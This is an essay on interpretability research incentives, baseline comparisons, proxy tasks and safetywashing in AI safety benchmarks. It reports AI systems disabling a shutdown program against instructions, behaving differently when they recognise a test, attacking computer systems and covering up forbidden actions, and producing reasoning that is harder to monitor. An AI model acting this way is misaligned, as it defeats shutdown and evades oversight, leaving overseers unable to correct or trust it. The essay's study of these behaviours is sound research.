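Interpretability teams have to satisfy people other than reviewers. The Google DeepMind researchers who tested SAEs have an employer, academic groups need grants, and both belong to a small community that favours some research agendas over others. Teams could choose weaker or stronger baselines depending on what their employers, funders and peers reward.

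Suppose a company asks its interpretability team to detect harmful requests. The team's new method catches 900 of 1,000 harmful test requests, and a linear probe with default settings catches 880. A week of tuning would raise the probe's total to 930, with no more false alarms. The team could then catch 30 more requests than it does with the new method, but it would look worse if the company judges it by whether the new method beats the probe.

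An employer who only wants the problem solved therefore gives the team a reason to tune an old method, as Netflix did for its contestants. But the team may worry that the company will stop paying for SAEs if a probe is good enough. Funders who have backed a particular agenda, or colleagues who have built careers on it, could create the same worry. Most of the direct evidence about these pressures is testimony, often from people with a stake in the answer.

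### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, nine months after publishing its negative results on SAEs, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped trying to explain fully how neural networks work. The team said it would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measure its progress on them.

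Under this approach, researchers first pick a goal that would help with future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Nobody can study future models yet, so they then pick a proxy task, a measurable problem on a present-day model, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. A proxy task is useful only if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

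Their main example comes from Anthropic. Its usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. The researchers computed a steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which made the model less aware of the test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post appeared, and put this example first among the case studies that had influenced him.

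SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although DeepMind's team says that in 2024, when it was working on SAEs, it would have expected them to help. The 8% figure may be flawed because, if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say it is important to check.

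They also think their own SAE research would have progressed much faster in 2024 if they had used proxy tasks instead of reconstruction error, because they did not know how small the error had to be for any practical purpose.

This account supports the idea that SAE researchers neglected baselines because they had no agreed task. But Nanda and colleagues also admit to something closer to novelty bias. They say that interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", have a strong bias towards exciting and "fancy" techniques, and that it often leads to poor decisions. The admission is more credible because people seldom gain by making one, though a team announcing a new approach has some reason to criticize its old one. The bias they describe is mainly a matter of taste. They mention researchers' incentives only in passing and don't say that anyone rewarded them for choosing complicated methods.

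### Trying the simplest method first

Nanda and colleagues recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something more complicated only if these fail.

The team followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving mathematics problems on a computer, the model was told that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. In some runs it disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Analysing the activations of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied,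 and they ended the investigation. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

Starting with the baseline changes a researcher's incentives. If the researcher who sorted customer reviews had begun with the older network, she would have had no lead to protect, and a good score would have meant she didn't need to invent a new method. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because someone who hopes to build a new method can still put little effort into the simple one, or stop improving it as soon as the new one works.

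The team also broadened its definition of its own work. It used to focus on research that both examined a model's internals and aimed to understand the model. It now accepts research that does either, such as a probe that serves only as an alarm or an explanation that comes from reading the model's reasoning. The team can now take credit for a prompt that outperforms an SAE, which would have been a defeat under the old definition. Because the team no longer needs baselines to lose, the new definition may protect them as much as the rule about simple methods does.

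Practical use also pushes teams towards simpler methods. Nanda and colleagues write that each extra component adds settings, code and places for bugs, and that nobody will use a method that is too complicated. An academic author whose program only has to produce a table of results feels this pressure much less.

### Whether Google is the reason

Nanda and colleagues ask whether they are saying all this because they need to prove themselves useful to Google. They answer no, saying that they have a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact and that people outside AI companies, including Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for much the same approach. Steinhardt co-wrote one of the 2018 essays on bad habits in machine learning research.

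The denial is weak evidence, because a team under pressure would probably say the same. Outsiders' agreement is better evidence, since it shows that people can reach this view without working for Google. But Google may still have influenced when DeepMind's team adopted it.

Even if Google did press the team to be useful, the pressure would probably improve the team's use of baselines. Such pressure seems more likely to distort a team's choice of problems. For example, a company might prefer work that improves its products to work that reveals their faults. Outsiders could check the effect on baselines by comparing how many of the team's papers included a well-tuned probe or prompt before and after the change.

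### Anthropic's priorities a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has given more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Several of his reasons concern the company's immediate needs. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has to find out why such things happen and explain the causes to the public, so it has good reason to want whatever works.

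The simplest way to catch misbehaviour is to read what a model writes, including its reasoning, and Lindsey is concerned that this baseline is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Lindsey is right, a simple method can become less effective even when researchers don't neglect it. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025 but might not be for a newer model, so researchers need to repeat comparisons with this baseline as models change.

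A weaker baseline doesn't prove that the alternative is good. Lindsey's team has tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team says that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Pressure from employers to do useful work could explain why two leading teams made similar changes. A simpler possible explanation is that both teams had found they could not fully explain a network. The two changes are not independent evidence for either explanation, because Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, and his team's work was its main example.

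### Two weeks to show signs of life

Several of the projects DeepMind's team describes came from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The team recommends a time limit for projects that start from curiosity rather than a fixed task. In its own work, it aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if it shows no promise.

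A short deadline could weaken baselines because tuning them takes time, and a worthless idea can look promising against a weak baseline. Nanda and colleagues suggest spending a few days on prompts, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate, but those days are a large part of a two-week project. The advice comes from mentors and isn't evidence of what fellows do.

They also make an exception that could let weak comparisons through. They say baselines are crucial when a project contributes a method but less central when it contributes understanding, where making a surprising prediction and testing it may be enough. In one MATS project, for example, fellows found that a model trained to reason differed from its base model mainly at certain points, such as where it wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The fellows had the base model write the answers and used the trained model only to determine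 when the base model should reconsider, which recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

Nanda and colleagues thought it mattered little whether the fellows had used the best method for finding the differences, although they still wanted baselines to put the combined model's performance in context. Their view is reasonable, since a discovery can be true whatever method produced it. But an author whose method would lose to a simple one can describe her paper as a contribution to understanding, and a reviewer may then not ask her to compare the two methods.

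### Papers accepted for a new method alone

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), written mostly by university researchers, also argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether its findings lead someone to do something useful that they would not otherwise have done. Its criteria are how precisely a paper describes such an action and how well the paper tests it.

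Orgad and colleagues blame the field's incentives for the shortage of such work. They say a paper can get accepted for methodological novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Lipton and Steinhardt made a similar argument about machine learning in 2018. Neither group supports it with acceptance rates, so it remains the opinion of experienced researchers.

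At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. That low threshold may explain why the share seems high for a workshop where authors had every reason to stress practical uses. If each paper had three reviewers who judged it independently, the complaint would need to appear in only about 8% of reviews to produce this figure (1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%). The figure also doesn't measure whether papers used strong baselines, since a paper can propose a practical use and still compare its method with a weak rival.

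Orgad and colleagues think interpretability lacks clear signals of success. In the rest of machine learning, they write, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks. That requirement did not produce strong baselines in document retrieval or film recommendation. Under Orgad and colleagues' own checklist, which goes beyond benchmark gains, a successful method should outperform standard baselines such as prompting and finetuning, work across different settings and random seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

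These demands go back to at least 2023, when Casper argued that weak evaluation was holding back progress towards practical tools. Orgad and colleagues cite him, and Nanda and colleagues credit him with making some of their points first. His warning came in the same year as the early SAE results, but AxBench did not let researchers compare SAEs directly with prompts until 2025. As in document retrieval after 2009, a published warning was not enough. DeepMind's team says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs confidently without testing them on practical tasks.

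Interpretability research has produced more useful results than its critics sometimes suggest. Orgad and colleagues mention an efficient form of finetuning that grew out of interpretability research, and a study that taught human chess players new concepts found inside a chess program. In another study, researchers traced which demonstrations were harming a robot's learning and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but not how often, because Orgad and colleagues picked them as successes and call them a relatively small fraction of the literature.

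### Whether proxy tasks start another score chase

A team that judges its work by proxy tasks could end up chasing scores again. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, referring to Goodhart's law. They give the example of a lie detector that only detects lies when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could score very well on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. They advise researchers to keep asking how success on a task could fail to reflect progress toward its goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

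According to the same post, Lindsey's team was more cautious about proxy tasks, which it found useful as a final check but not as a guide during the research. In its work on Sonnet 4.5, for example, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it misbehave more. If the researchers had kept the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have inflated the quantity they were trying to measure.

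A commenter on the post objected to practical goals more generally, arguing that the most important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The post concedes that some researchers should pursue basic science, but says that too many already do. This dispute is about which problems to study, and curiosity-driven researchers still need a fair comparison if they claim that their method works better than another.

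The Netflix Prize suggests that a contest on proxy tasks would not weaken baselines as long as a prompt or a probe could win. The greater risk is that the score rises for reasons unrelated to the goal.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many AI safety tests rise with a model's general ability. Suppose a company's new model scores 70 on a test of truthfulness, up from 60 for its previous model, and the company credits its safety training. If other models of the same general ability score 69 without that training, it probably contributed about one point. The company compared its new model with a less capable one, but the right baseline is an equally capable model.

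To find out how often this matters, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They standardised the scores and arranged them in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then found the set of weights, *PC*₁, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Each model's total, *B* · *PC*₁, is its capabilities score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.

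Finally, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgment | 82.2% |
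| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resistance to jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

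The individual correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 82% would be roughly 64% to 92%, and the interval for BBQ's −37% would include zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because models from the same company tend to resemble each other.

A benchmark that correlates highly with ability may still measure something else. Companies with the most capable models may do the most safety training, and some safety properties may improve as models become more capable. But researchers cannot credit a higher score to safety work unless they control for ability. The cleanest way to do this is to compare the same model with and without the safety method. Ren and colleagues consider this a good norm but expect people to ignore it, as happened with earlier robustness measures that controlled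 for ability. They prefer measures designed to leave ability out.

Their best example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which is lower for better models. If *c* is the confidence a model states and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term measures calibration, while the second shrinks as an accurate model gets more accurate.

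Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Another is right 95% of the time but always states 80%.

| Model | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, 60% confident | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% accurate, 80% confident | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

The second model's estimates of its own reliability are worse, but its score is much better. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation.

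Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability work gets presented as safety work. People assume that whatever well-known safety researchers publish is about safety, companies want to appear responsible, and researchers want to appeal to grantmakers. The third is a direct claim about pressure from funders, but they offer no data on grants. They also give an example of a company using the wrong measure, though it doesn't show why the company did so. Google DeepMind had reported accuracy on BBQ's unambiguous questions, where the text gives the answer, as evidence of safety. The benchmark's creators had included these questions only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, and accuracy on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

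### What researchers have found since

Newer benchmarks show that researchers can at least partly separate safety from ability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguished honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, although most leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and the models' ratings on a public leaderboard. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues had pointed out, because random scores would also produce one.

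Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a benchmark appears to measure safety or just capability can depend on how researchers score it. They ran four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, models classify records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Models' average accuracy on the two kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records they classified correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores.

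R-Judge's main score also lacked a very simple baseline. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of flagged records that are truly unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record unsafe has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the test, 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, which anyone could have calculated without running a model. Five of the 21 models with usable answers had a lower F1, even though all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The average of the program's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records is 0.5, no better than chance.

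Wang and colleagues also showed that small samples of models can be misleading. When they had tested seven models, those better at clearing safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

In the broadest check so far, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, so a company's choice of benchmark can decide whether its model looks safer than a competitor's. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues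 had warned two years earlier against using part of the score as a measure of safety.
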